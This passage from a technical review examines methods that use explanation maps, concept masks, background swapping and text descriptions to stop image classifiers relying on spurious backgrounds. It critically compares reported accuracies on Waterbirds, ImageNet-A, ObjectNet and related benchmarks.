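Elisha and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to list candidate concepts for each class. They then run Grounded-SAM on 30 images of the class. Grounded-SAM combines a model that locates whatever a phrase names with one that traces its outline. They keep a concept if Grounded-SAM finds it in at least 15% of the images. A second filter requires the regions for a class's concepts to have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 20% with the object's outline, but it removed no further concepts. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, nearly four per class. The mask for a training image covers every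 region where Grounded-SAM finds one of its class's concepts.

On average, a concept appeared in 29% of the images. If this figure refers to images of the concept's own class, a typical image contains only about one detected concept, and some contain none.

The filtering has a modest and rather odd effect on accuracy.

| Filter (minimum occurrence / overlap) | Concepts | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
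|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 26.01% | 47.19% |
| 5% / 10% | 2,435 | 25.13% | 44.92% |
| 15% / 20% | 1,852 | 27.92% | 48.51% |
| 40% / 40% | 694 | 24.59% | 44.23% |

ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes. Elisha and colleagues suggest that the loose filter lets in noisy concepts and the strict filter discards useful ones. But the version with no filter did better than both, even though noise should harm it most.

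Grounded-SAM can't locate an abstract concept such as "aggressive behaviour", though the language model seldom proposed one. It also misses parts more often when they fill less than 2% of an image, like the beak of a distant bird. For specialised images such as medical scans, Elisha and colleagues recommend concept lists from experts or from a language model trained for the field.

A more basic problem is that the language model's lists can mix parts of an object with things that usually accompany it, and no step in the procedure separates the two. Elisha and colleagues count this context as an advantage, citing a branch for a lorikeet and water for a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that included the water would reinforce the shortcut that the method is meant to remove. The filters would not reliably exclude water, because it is common in pictures of ducks and the overlap test applies to all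 of a class's concepts together.

### Passing the score back through the network

RobustViT's maps depend on gradients of the attention weights. Elisha and colleagues replace them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed for earlier kinds of image classifier. It starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If unit k has relevance R_k, and input i contributed aᵢwᵢₖ to it (activation times weight), then input i receives

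$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances in every layer add up to the score. This is the conservation property:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

Suppose a waterbird score of 10 is the sum of 6 from one unit and 4 from another. The beak contributed 3 to the first unit and the water contributed 1, so the beak receives 4.5 of the 6 and the water receives 1.5. They contributed equally to the second unit, so each receives 2 of the 4. In total, the beak receives 6.5 and the water receives 3.5, which add up to the original 10.

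Elisha and colleagues chose this kind of map, arguing that conservation ensures a faithful redistribution of the score, but Bach and colleagues had already shown that conservation isn't enough. For example, in a linear classifier, the bird might add 3 to the waterbird score and the land behind it subtract 1, for a total of 2. The sensible relevances are 3 and −1. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute contributions gives 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2 but make the land look like evidence for a waterbird. The tuning loss also needs relevances between 0 and 1, and once the map is on that scale, its values no longer add up to the score.

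Transformers need extra rules, because the attention weights themselves depend on the image and are part of what the map has to explain. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, provide the version that Elisha and colleagues cite. Let A be the attention weights, V the vectors that they combine, and O = AV the result. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor, so the attention weight A_ji receives

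$$\sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp}}.$$

Activation functions and normalisation layers, which rescale each vector, pass their relevance on unchanged. Normalisation layers are treated this way because a linear approximation would assign nearly all their relevance to a constant. The softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1, is harder to handle because it produces equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. AttnLRP assigns that part to a bias term, and relevance is conserved only if the bias term's share is included in the total.

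*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early transformer versions of relevance propagation left out the MLP blocks. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing versions ignore positional encoding, which gives the position of each patch or word, and that this also breaks conservation.

The formula that Elisha and colleagues give is much simpler than AttnLRP. It divides relevance among patches by attention weight alone, leaving out V and the MLP blocks. It conserves relevance, but it is presumably a simplification of what they ran.

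### Three loss terms

Let r_p be the relevance of patch p on a scale from 0 to 1, and p_c(x) the probability that the network gives to class c. M_p is 1 for the N₁ patches inside the concept mask and 0 for the N₀ patches outside it. The loss has three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{concept}} &= -\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_p M_p\log r_p\\
L_{\text{non-concept}} &= -\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_p (1-M_p)\log(1-r_p)\\
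L_{\text{cls}} &= -\log\max_c p_c(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Their overall weights are 0.4, 0.96 and 0.2. The concept term is undefined for an image in which Grounded-SAM found nothing, because it would divide by zero.

A patch outside the mask adds 2.3 to the non-concept sum if its relevance is 0.9, but only 0.1 if its relevance is 0.1. These patches include more than the background, because the concepts cover roughly 35% of the relevant region. If the mask contains only a bird's beak and wings, the loss also discourages the network from using the rest of the bird.

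The classification term makes the network more confident in its current prediction. If the network gives "newt" a probability of 0.6, the term equals 0.51, and minimizing it pushes the probability towards 1, whether or not the animal is a newt. Elisha and colleagues say that the term keeps the tuned network consistent with the original one, but the formula refers only to the current prediction. Chefer and colleagues more accurately call the same term "confidence boosting".

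### Different figures for the same experiment

Elisha and colleagues tuned three transformers and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-V2, for 50 passes over 1,500 images, again three from each of 500 classes. In the main comparison, they averaged results over five random choices of classes. The next table shows those results for ViT-B, a standard mid-sized vision transformer, alongside results from their comparison of concept masks with object masks. The main comparison's starting figures come from the project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*.

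| Test set | Main comparison, before | Main comparison, after | Mask comparison, before | Mask comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 13.26% | 27.76% | 16.09% | 26.05% |
| ObjectNet | 33.26% | 54.28% | 35.12% | 42.29% |
| ImageNet-R | 30.26% | 48.47% | 33.81% | 36.69% |

These should be the same network and the same method, yet the gain on ObjectNet is 21 points in one case and 7 in the other. Other experiments in the paper give 24.11%, 27.82% and 27.92% for the tuned ViT-B on ImageNet-A. The supplement to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports standard deviations of 0.14 points on ImageNet-A and 0.82 on ObjectNet, so the choice of classes can't account for the differences, which the supplement doesn't mention. The smaller gains are probably the safer guide, because they are closer to those of RobustViT, which raised ViT-B's accuracy from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A and from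 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet. Because the results vary this much between experiments, comparisons are informative mainly within a single experiment.

None of these test sets isolates a known spurious feature the way Waterbirds does. ImageNet-A photographs are hard to classify for many reasons, so higher accuracy on them doesn't establish that a network has stopped using the background.

### How much the concepts add

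To test their central claim, Elisha and colleagues kept the same loss but replaced the concept masks with ground-truth outlines of whole objects. The table shows percentage accuracy for ViT-B and DINOv2, another vision transformer. SI-Score is an artificial test set that varies the position, rotation and size of objects.

| Test set | ViT-B, before | ViT-B, objects | ViT-B, concepts | DINOv2, before | DINOv2, objects | DINOv2, concepts |
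|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.53 | 80.25 | 82.57 | 83.15 | 82.04 | 83.62 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.09 | 24.12 | 26.05 | 17.52 | 25.91 | 27.88 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.81 | 35.95 | 36.69 | 35.20 | 37.14 | 38.02 |
| ObjectNet | 35.12 | 41.70 | 42.29 | 36.78 | 43.15 | 43.91 |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.18 | 46.31 | 46.82 | 40.25 | 47.73 | 48.19 |

On ImageNet-A, ordinary object masks account for 8.0 of ViT-B's 10.0-point gain. On ObjectNet, they account for about nine tenths of the gain with either network. When Elisha and colleagues gave Grounded-SAM only the class name, its masks worked almost as well as the ground-truth outlines. Most of the robustness gain can therefore be achieved without a list of concepts or hand-drawn masks.

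The concepts make a clearer difference on ordinary ImageNet, where object masks lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 1.3 points and concept masks raised it by 1.0. This might be because some concept masks include context, which is still useful when the test photographs resemble the training ones. Elisha and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They also didn't try masks from the wrong image, a control that Liang and colleagues ran with boxes on bird photographs. It would show how much of the gain from object masks depends on where the object is.

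RRDA, one of the comparison methods, uses explanations to guide changes to the training images instead of constraining the maps. In the main comparison, it raised ViT-B's accuracy on rotated objects from 40.26% to 50.73%, while concept-guided tuning raised it to 52.15%.

### Classes that were not in the tuning set

Half of the ImageNet classes had no images in the tuning set, and accuracy on them improved about as much as on the others. Averaged over the four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose 7.3 points for the classes in the tuning set and 8.0 for the rest, and on ObjectNet it rose 6.1 and 6.5 points. Elisha and colleagues conclude that the method improves the network's reasoning in general instead of teaching it cues for particular classes.

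If so, the particular concepts can't matter much, because the network was never trained on concept masks for the unseen classes. It may have learned a general tendency to focus on the main object, which whole-object masks can also teach. RobustViT's gains also carried over to unseen classes.

However, the reported numbers are in doubt. ViT-B scores 22.95% on the tuned classes of ImageNet-A and 25.43% on the unseen ones, which can't average to the 27.76% in the main comparison because both are lower. All 24 starting accuracies for ConvNeXt-V2 also match, to the first decimal place, those that Chefer and colleagues published in 2022 for a different network, the vision transformer ViT AugReg. After tuning, ViT-B's accuracies on the tuned classes match RobustViT's to the same precision on every test set except ordinary ImageNet. These matches are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper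 doesn't explain them. Until someone resolves these problems, the claim about unseen classes rests mainly on the RobustViT experiments.

### Removing one loss term at a time

Both groups measured the effect of leaving out part of the loss. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-A, in per cent. DeiT-B is a transformer of the same size as ViT-B, trained on ImageNet with a different recipe.

| Version | Concept masks, ViT-B | RobustViT, ViT-B | RobustViT, DeiT-B |
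|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 16.09 | 16.0 | 12.9 |
| All three terms | 24.11 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| No classification term | 17.96 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| No penalty outside the mask | 19.14 | 19.1 | 13.2 |
| No reward inside the mask | 24.10 | 24.1 | 17.9 |
| True labels in the classification term | 21.35 | 21.5 | 17.2 |

The two ViT-B columns are nearly identical, even though the masks, maps and alignment losses differ. This raises the same doubt as before, so the 2022 figures are a safer basis for conclusions.

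Without the classification term, ViT-B keeps only about a quarter of its gain. Elisha and colleagues write that tuning on the alignment loss alone produces maps that closely resemble the masks but severely reduces accuracy, and Chefer and colleagues say much the same. If they are right, a network can become only slightly more robust even when its maps fit the masks well. The drop in their tables is smaller than their wording suggests. Without the term, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 81.5% to 77.8% for RobustViT's ViT-B and from 81.5% to 79.8% for the version with concept masks.

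DeiT-B depends much less on the classification term, and most of its improvement comes from constraining the map. Without the classification term, the network keeps 2.6 points of its 4.3-point gain on ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on ObjectNet (36.1%) is slightly higher than with all three terms (35.9%).

Neither group reports a run with only the classification term. That term uses no mask or explanation, so such a run would show directly how much of the gain depends on them. The closest run is the version without the outside penalty, which has only the classification term and the reward inside the mask. It gained 3.1 points on ViT-B and 0.3 on DeiT-B. Confidence boosting may therefore help ViT-B a little by itself, but it seems to work mainly when combined with the penalty.

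With concept masks, the reward for relevance inside the mask encourages the network to use parts such as the beak and the wings. Removing this reward changed ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.01 points, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.34% to 34.37%, close to the 33.81% before tuning.

### More faithful maps, slightly better accuracy

If the method works by correcting what the network relies on, more faithful maps should give better results. Elisha and colleagues compared four kinds of map for tuning ViT-B. Achtibat and colleagues had already tested how faithful three of them are on a ViT-B. They removed the patches of an image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, plotted the network's confidence for each order, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means the map better predicts which patches matter.

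| Map | Faithfulness score | ImageNet-A after tuning | ImageNet-R after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 25.88% | 43.32% |
| Gradient rollout (the kind RobustViT uses) | 2.60 | 26.43% | 46.92% |
| Iterated integrated attributions | not tested | 26.94% | 47.58% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 27.82% | 48.54% |

More faithful maps go with higher accuracy, but the effect on ImageNet-A is small. Grad-CAM's faithfulness on this transformer is hardly better than the 0.01 of a random map, yet tuning with it gave an accuracy only two points below AttnLRP's. Measured from the 13.26% in the main comparison, which these figures match best, Grad-CAM gained 12.6 points and AttnLRP 14.6. The choice of map mattered more on ImageNet-R, where Grad-CAM gained 13.1 points and AttnLRP 18.3.

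The two experiments may not have used exactly the same maps. Much of AttnLRP's score on vision transformers comes from a noise-reducing rule that Elisha and colleagues don't mention using. The rule also raised an older relevance method's score from 2.53 to 6.06.

Achtibat and colleagues' scores also come from networks that had not been trained on their own maps. After tuning, Elisha and colleagues checked only how well the maps matched the outlines of objects. For ViT-B, the overlap (IoU) rose from 62.9% to 68.2%, which makes the maps more plausible. They did not repeat the patch-removal test, so it is unknown whether the maps stayed as faithful as before. In Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiment, the maps became less faithful.

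## Giving the same masks to methods without an explanation loss

An explanation loss adds both a mask and a rule that compares the network's explanation with the mask. Plain training has neither, so a gain over plain training could come from the mask alone. A matched-mask control tests whether the explanation is needed by using the same masks in ordinary training. For example, if the masks mark which pixels belong to a bird, the control can remove or replace the background before training. The wrong-region controls in visual question answering tested a different question, whether the marked regions had to be right.

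*Where Not to Learn*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, compares a new explanation loss with two such controls.

### The few regions that sustain a prediction

Their explanation comes from hiding parts of an image and recording how the output changes. The program divides the image into 50 regions. For a set S of regions, let x_S be the image with everything outside S blanked out, and x_∖S the image with only S blanked out. The score of the set is

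$$F(S) = p(y\mid x_S) + 1 - p(y\mid x_{\setminus S}),$$

where p(y | ·) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A set scores high if the network recognises the class from S alone and fails to recognise it without S. There are too many sets to try them all, so the search is greedy. It takes the region with the highest score, then the region that raises the score most when added to the first, and so on. It stops when the chosen regions alone give a probability above 0.8, or when it has ten of them.

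Suppose a picture has two regions, a bird and the lake behind it, and the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.6 from the bird alone, 0.7 from the lake alone, 0.95 from both and 0.5 from a blank image. The lake scores 0.7 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.1 and the bird scores 0.6 + 1 − 0.7 = 0.9, so the search picks the lake first. It then adds the bird, which raises the score to 0.95 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.45.

With v_r for the region chosen in round r and S_r for the first r regions, the two losses for one image are

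$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{deviation}} &= F(\{v_1\}) \quad\text{if } v_1 \text{ is outside the mask,}\\
L_{\text{redundancy}} &= \sum_{r\ge 2}\max\big(0,\;F(S_r)-F(S_{r-1})\big)\quad\text{over those } v_r \text{ outside the mask.}
\end{aligned}$$

In the example, the deviation loss is 1.1 because the lake came first, and the redundancy loss is zero because the bird is inside the mask. Background regions that the search doesn't select add no penalty, whereas the 2017 loss penalises the gradient on every marked pixel.

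Chen and colleagues hold the ranking fixed during each weight update, so the gradient passes only through the network's outputs on the partly blanked images. Lowering F for the lake therefore trains the network to be less confident when only the lake is visible and more confident when the lake is missing. Training on images without backgrounds also has the second effect. Because the explanation determines which altered images the network trains on, this loss is more similar to the controls than a gradient penalty is. It also avoids the problem of flat gradients, because blanking out a lake is a large change. But a mostly blank picture looks nothing like a photograph, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network treats intact images.

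As a side effect, the redundancy loss may weaken the network's response to the bird as well as the lake. Each update treats the earlier score F(S_{r−1}) as a constant, so if the search picks part of the bird first and the lake second, training can reduce the penalty only by lowering the score of the two together.

The search needs many passes through the network, so the researchers applied the losses only at every tenth training step and only to images that the network already classified correctly with a probability above 0.75. Even so, one pass over the data took between 1.8 and 10.9 times as long as plain training.

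### Background removal and background swapping

The experiments used two sets of photographs with object outlines: ImageNet-S, which covers 919 ImageNet classes, and Saliency-Bench, which comes from MS COCO. The first control, background removal, replaces everything outside the outline with an average colour in a random share of the training images. The second, background swapping, pastes the object onto the background of another training photograph whose object has been removed. Both controls use the ordinary classification loss. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

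| Dataset and network | Plain training | Background removal | Background swapping | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.61 | 64.35 | 64.78 | 65.43 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.82 | 57.45 | 58.76 | 58.06 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.16 | 56.29 | 55.91 | 55.90 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.05 | 80.05 | 80.62 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.05 | 76.94 | 74.89 | 79.44 |
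| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.30 | 70.76 | 69.13 | 73.14 |
| Average | 64.17 | 67.64 | 67.35 | 68.64 |

The explanation loss has the highest average, but one of the controls scores highest in three of the six settings. Background removal, which uses no explanation, achieves on average more than three quarters of the explanation loss's gain over plain training. Much of that comes from the ResNet on Saliency-Bench, and without that setting the share falls to just under half.

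In that setting, all the methods with access to masks gained between 14 and 15 points: both controls, the new loss, the 2017 loss and two penalties on Grad-CAM maps. Such similar gains from such different methods probably have a common cause, which could be the masks or something about the plain training run that made its accuracy unusually low. A run with wrong masks would help distinguish these, but the paper doesn't include one.

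Most of the explanation loss's lead over the controls comes from the ViT and the ResNet on ImageNet-S. With the ViT, the explanation loss barely beat plain training, and it leads the controls because they lowered accuracy. The researchers had also studied two of their method's settings with the ViT on ImageNet-S, which may have given the method an advantage. The ResNet result is more convincing, since the explanation loss beat plain training by 2.8 points and the better control by 2.4.

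The backgrounds in these photographs help predict the label, as they did in the tests on VOC and COCO, which could explain why the controls did badly with the ViT. It is still unknown whether the explanation loss or the controls would do better on unusual backgrounds.

### Better maps with lower accuracy

The same experiments show that a network's attribution maps can score better while its accuracy falls. One comparison method penalises Grad-CAM attribution outside the mask, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the leaf discs, and uses a related kind of map for transformers. With the ViT on ImageNet-S, this penalty raised the pointing-game score from 87% to 91%, but accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. An L₁ loss on the same maps gave a pointing-game score of 91% and an accuracy of 71%.

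The rise in the pointing-game score may be partly noise. Nearly all the scores are averages of three whole-number percentages, which suggests that each run was scored on only about 100 images. The nine-point fall in accuracy is far larger than the variation between runs.

Whether a network seems to have improved can also depend on the map used to check it. After training with the same Grad-CAM-type penalty on Saliency-Bench, the ViT's pointing-game score rose from 38% to 44% when measured with RISE, which covers random parts of the image, but fell from 49% to 41% when measured with the greedy search.

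Removing parts of the new loss gave similar results. For CLIP and the ResNet, the deviation loss alone produced nearly all the gain in accuracy. For the ViT, it raised accuracy by 2.1 points while the pointing-game score fell slightly, and adding the redundancy loss raised accuracy by another 3.3 points.

### An agent that taps on phone screens

Chen and colleagues also applied their loss to AgentCPM-GUI, a language model that operates a phone. It receives a request and a screenshot, writes brief reasoning and gives an action, such as the coordinates of a tap. The researchers collected 936 single-step Android tasks, each with a box around the correct button.

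The agent produces a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) instead of a class, so they changed the score. For each token in the intended reasoning and action, they add the token's probability when only the selected screen regions are visible, and one minus its probability when those regions are hidden. The search picks at most two regions.

This experiment also had two controls. One used the same boxes to blur or blank out the rest of the screen in half of the training examples. The other used reinforcement learning, in which the agent made four attempts at each task and received a full reward for a tap inside the box, and less the further outside it tapped.

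The paper reports success rates of 84.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% for blurring, 87.7% for reinforcement learning and 89.2% for the explanation loss. It doesn't state the size of the test set, but these rates and the eight related percentages are all consistent with 65 screens. The results below assume that size.

| Training method | Correct taps out of 65 | Screens where the map's top region was on the target |
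|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55 | 53 |
| Blurring outside the box | 56 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57 | 50 |
| Explanation loss | 58 | 56 |

Adjacent methods in the ranking then differ by a single tap. The evidence for the explanation loss would be strongest if it succeeded on every screen where ordinary fine-tuning did, plus three more. Even then, two equally good methods would produce a three-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. The researchers trained each agent only once and describe the study as a preliminary proof of concept.

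Reinforcement learning produced more correct taps than ordinary fine-tuning, but worse maps. The agent's map missed the button on 15 screens, yet the agent still tapped the right place on eight of them.

### Pasting the birds onto other backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer tested their method, Automated Background Swapping, on data with a strong shortcut. It needs masks for only a small part of the training set. For Waterbirds, one person marked the bird in 287 of the 4,795 training images by selecting squares on a 16 × 16 grid. This took just over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image.

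They used these images to train a detector, a small network that estimates for each square whether it contains part of the bird, and ran it on the whole training set. From its output they derived two masks for each image. The strict mask cuts out the bird with as little background as possible, and the generous mask removes every trace of the bird from the background. An image-filling network then paints over the hole left by the bird. During training, the program rotates, resizes and moves each bird and pastes it onto a random background, drawn equally often from the pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. The classifier trains on these composites with the ordinary loss. The trained classifier works on normal photographs without the detector.

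The two-input bird classifier f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates why this works. Every bird now appears on land half the time and on water half the time. If ℓ is the usual classification loss as a function of the score in favour of the correct answer, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(w_1+w_2)+\ell(w_1-w_2)\big]\;\ge\;\ell(w_1).$$

The inequality holds because ℓ curves upwards, and the two sides are equal only when w₂ = 0. The best weight on the background is therefore zero for any weight on the bird. The ordinary loss alone now separates bird from background, which it could not do on the original images.

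Roder and Schweighofer compared their method with several that use group labels. CORAL is designed to make the network's internal features statistically alike on land and on water. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. They also included a 2021 method that uses the exact outline of every training bird to add images with the surroundings replaced and images with the bird painted out. It trains the network to be less confident on the images without the bird. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and the table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs.

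| Method | Extra information | With mismatched training images | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | Background labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| CORAL | Background labels | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| DFR | Group labels | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| The 2021 method | Exact outline of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | 287 coarse masks | 93.0% | 92.2% |

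Removing the mismatched images made almost no difference to background swapping, because that method creates its own. Without such images, the group-based methods all did worse than plain training. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, background swapping still reached 89.8% without mismatched images, while the 2021 method fell to 45.5%.

None of the comparison methods used an explanation loss, so the experiment doesn't show what one could achieve with the same 287 masks. On the similar Waterbirds-100, the best explanation loss in Yang's thesis reached about 85%, using a map for every image. All these methods had some help from mismatched validation images. Roder and Schweighofer tuned their settings partly by worst-group accuracy on a validation set that contains such images.

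With background swapping, masks that included too much background around the bird lowered accuracy only slightly, but masks that left out parts of the bird lowered it a lot. This matches what Ghitu and colleagues found when their masks covered part of the object. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered less. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background lowered accuracy by only about two points.

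### Dog breeds and a model told to ignore the background

Spawrious contains computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. In its one-to-one version, 90% of each breed's training pictures have a background typical of that breed, and the rest have one that all breeds share. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another, and the test set swaps the pairs. The detector was trained on 400 images, using masks from the segmentation model SAM3 instead of hand-drawn ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent at the three difficulty levels.

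| Method | One-to-one: easy | One-to-one: medium | One-to-one: hard | Many-to-many: easy | Many-to-many: medium | Many-to-many: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| The 2021 method | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| Background swapping | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
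| CLIP, used directly | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 72.8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 81.8 | 73.8 |

Background swapping did best among the trained classifiers in four of the six tests, though its lead over the 2021 method was often small. In the easiest test, it did no better than plain training. Group DRO did well in the one-to-one tests, where the shared background partly breaks the shortcut, but it did worse than plain training in the many-to-many tests.

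The last two rows are models that had no training on the task. Qwen3-VL was prompted to name the breed in the picture, with the instruction "Ignore the background for your answer." It and CLIP each beat background swapping in three of the six tests. On Waterbirds, Qwen3-VL's worst-group accuracy was only 70.6%, and it did much worse without the instruction. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are easier for these models because their training data contains so many pictures of dogs. If a general model already recognizes the classes well, telling it what to ignore can work better than retraining a smaller network. That was not the case for Qwen3-VL on Waterbirds, although newer models may do better.

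Background swapping can only deal with shortcuts in the background, not spurious features on the object itself. Its composites can also be implausible, so its creators recommend checking them before using the method in safety-critical work.

### Other Waterbirds results from 2026

Several other recent methods do well on Waterbirds-95 without masks or explanations. Most of them depend on finding the few mismatched images and giving them more influence.

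Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, find them through the network's early mistakes. Suppose that a share ρ of the training images has a matching background, and that the network's first answers follow the background except in a small share ε of cases. The proportion of mismatched images among its mistakes is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

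For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this proportion is 72%, although only 5% of all the images are mismatched. Their method sends the misclassified images to a separate branch of the classifier, which specialises in them. On Waterbirds, the "hard" landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water. The approach is limited because the formula gives a proportion of zero when every background matches (ρ = 1).

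*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) groups similar images within each class and uses an image generator to make more examples of the rare groups. It adds these to the training set, then retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Adding the training images alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, retraining the last layer alone raised it to 85.9%, and doing both raised it to 89.5%.

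Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, use validation images with known backgrounds to build a reference set of birds on mismatched backgrounds. They then calculate how to turn the training set into the reference set with the least total change, matching landbirds only with landbirds and waterbirds only with waterbirds. This gives each training image a number fᵢ, which is lower when the image fits the reference set better. The image's weight in training is proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how much the weights differ. On average, waterbirds on land count about ten times as much as they would with equal weights. The method is also robust to wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.3%, while Group DRO's fell from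 90.6% to 52.2%. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large losses, and wrong labels also cause large losses.

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) label the background in ten images per group and use CLIP's image vectors to estimate it in the others. They then train a small network on top of the unchanged CLIP model to give similar vectors to birds of the same species on different backgrounds.

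| Method | Extra information | Plain training, same paper | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roder and Schweighofer | 287 coarse masks | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | Background labels for validation images | 62.6% | 90.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | None | 73.2% | 89.5% |
| Garg and colleagues | None | 63.3% | 88.0% |
| Nadir and colleagues | Ten labelled images per group, bird species | 58.1% | 87.1% |

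All five are well above the 76.5% that GALS reached on this dataset with a prompt and an explanation loss. Their ranking is much less meaningful. The method with the lowest score has the largest gain over its own baseline, 29 points. But that baseline is a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors, whereas Roder and Schweighofer, Luo and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues all train a ResNet-50. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of plain training ranges from 20% to 84% depending on the experimental setting. Even the same method, Group DRO, scores 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments but 90.7% in the table that Garg and colleagues took partly from earlier work. That difference is larger than the one between the first and last methods listed here.

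## Training on text descriptions without heat maps

Masks, boxes and heat maps mark where the relevant feature is, but text can also guide training without marking a location. A classifier first turns a picture into a vector, often called an embedding, and then assigns a class to the vector. Several methods use text to change these embeddings so that two pictures of waterbirds end up close together whatever the background. Unlike GALS, these methods don't need a faithful attribution map, but they depend heavily on what the text model has learned.

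### Two ways to add a language model

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) use labelled images without captions. Their only text is one description per class. A small language model with frozen weights turns each description into a vector, and these vectors guide training.

In the explicit version, the program takes a batch of N images and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of image vectors, which gives a table S_v. It makes a second table, S_l, from the descriptions of the images' classes. Training minimises

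$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l\rVert^2,$$

where L_cls is the usual classification loss. If the descriptions of a cat and a dog are more alike than those of a cat and a lorry, the image vectors should be too.

With only two classes, the text contributes a single number to the loss, the similarity s between the two class descriptions. Two images of the same class share a description, so their target similarity is 1, while two images of different classes have a target of s. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, a network that uses only the background can meet these targets perfectly, so the loss doesn't favor either the bird or the background.

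The implicit version uses no descriptions and instead inserts the frozen layers of the language model between the image encoder and the classifier. A trainable layer compresses the image features to 384 numbers, the language layers process them as if they were a single word, and another trainable layer passes the result to the classifier. Training uses the ordinary classification loss. Gowda and colleagues suggest that the language layers act as an attention filter, but attention distributes weight among several words or patches, and these layers receive only one input.

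They tested both versions with a ResNet-18 on three datasets with shortcuts. In Tinted-CIFAR10, each of the ten classes has its own colour tint during training. In Skewed-CelebA, the task is to recognise gender in portraits, and nearly all the blond people in the training set are women. The third dataset is Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Plain training | Explicit | Implicit |
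|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted-CIFAR10, all | 16.5 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| Skewed-CelebA, all | 61.3 | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| Skewed-CelebA, blond men | 56.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Skewed-CelebA, non-blond women | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Waterbirds, all | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

The gains on the portraits are large. On Waterbirds, Gowda and colleagues report that the implicit version improves accuracy by 66% for waterbirds on land, but the absolute gain is less than eight percentage points, and the network still misclassifies four in five of these birds.

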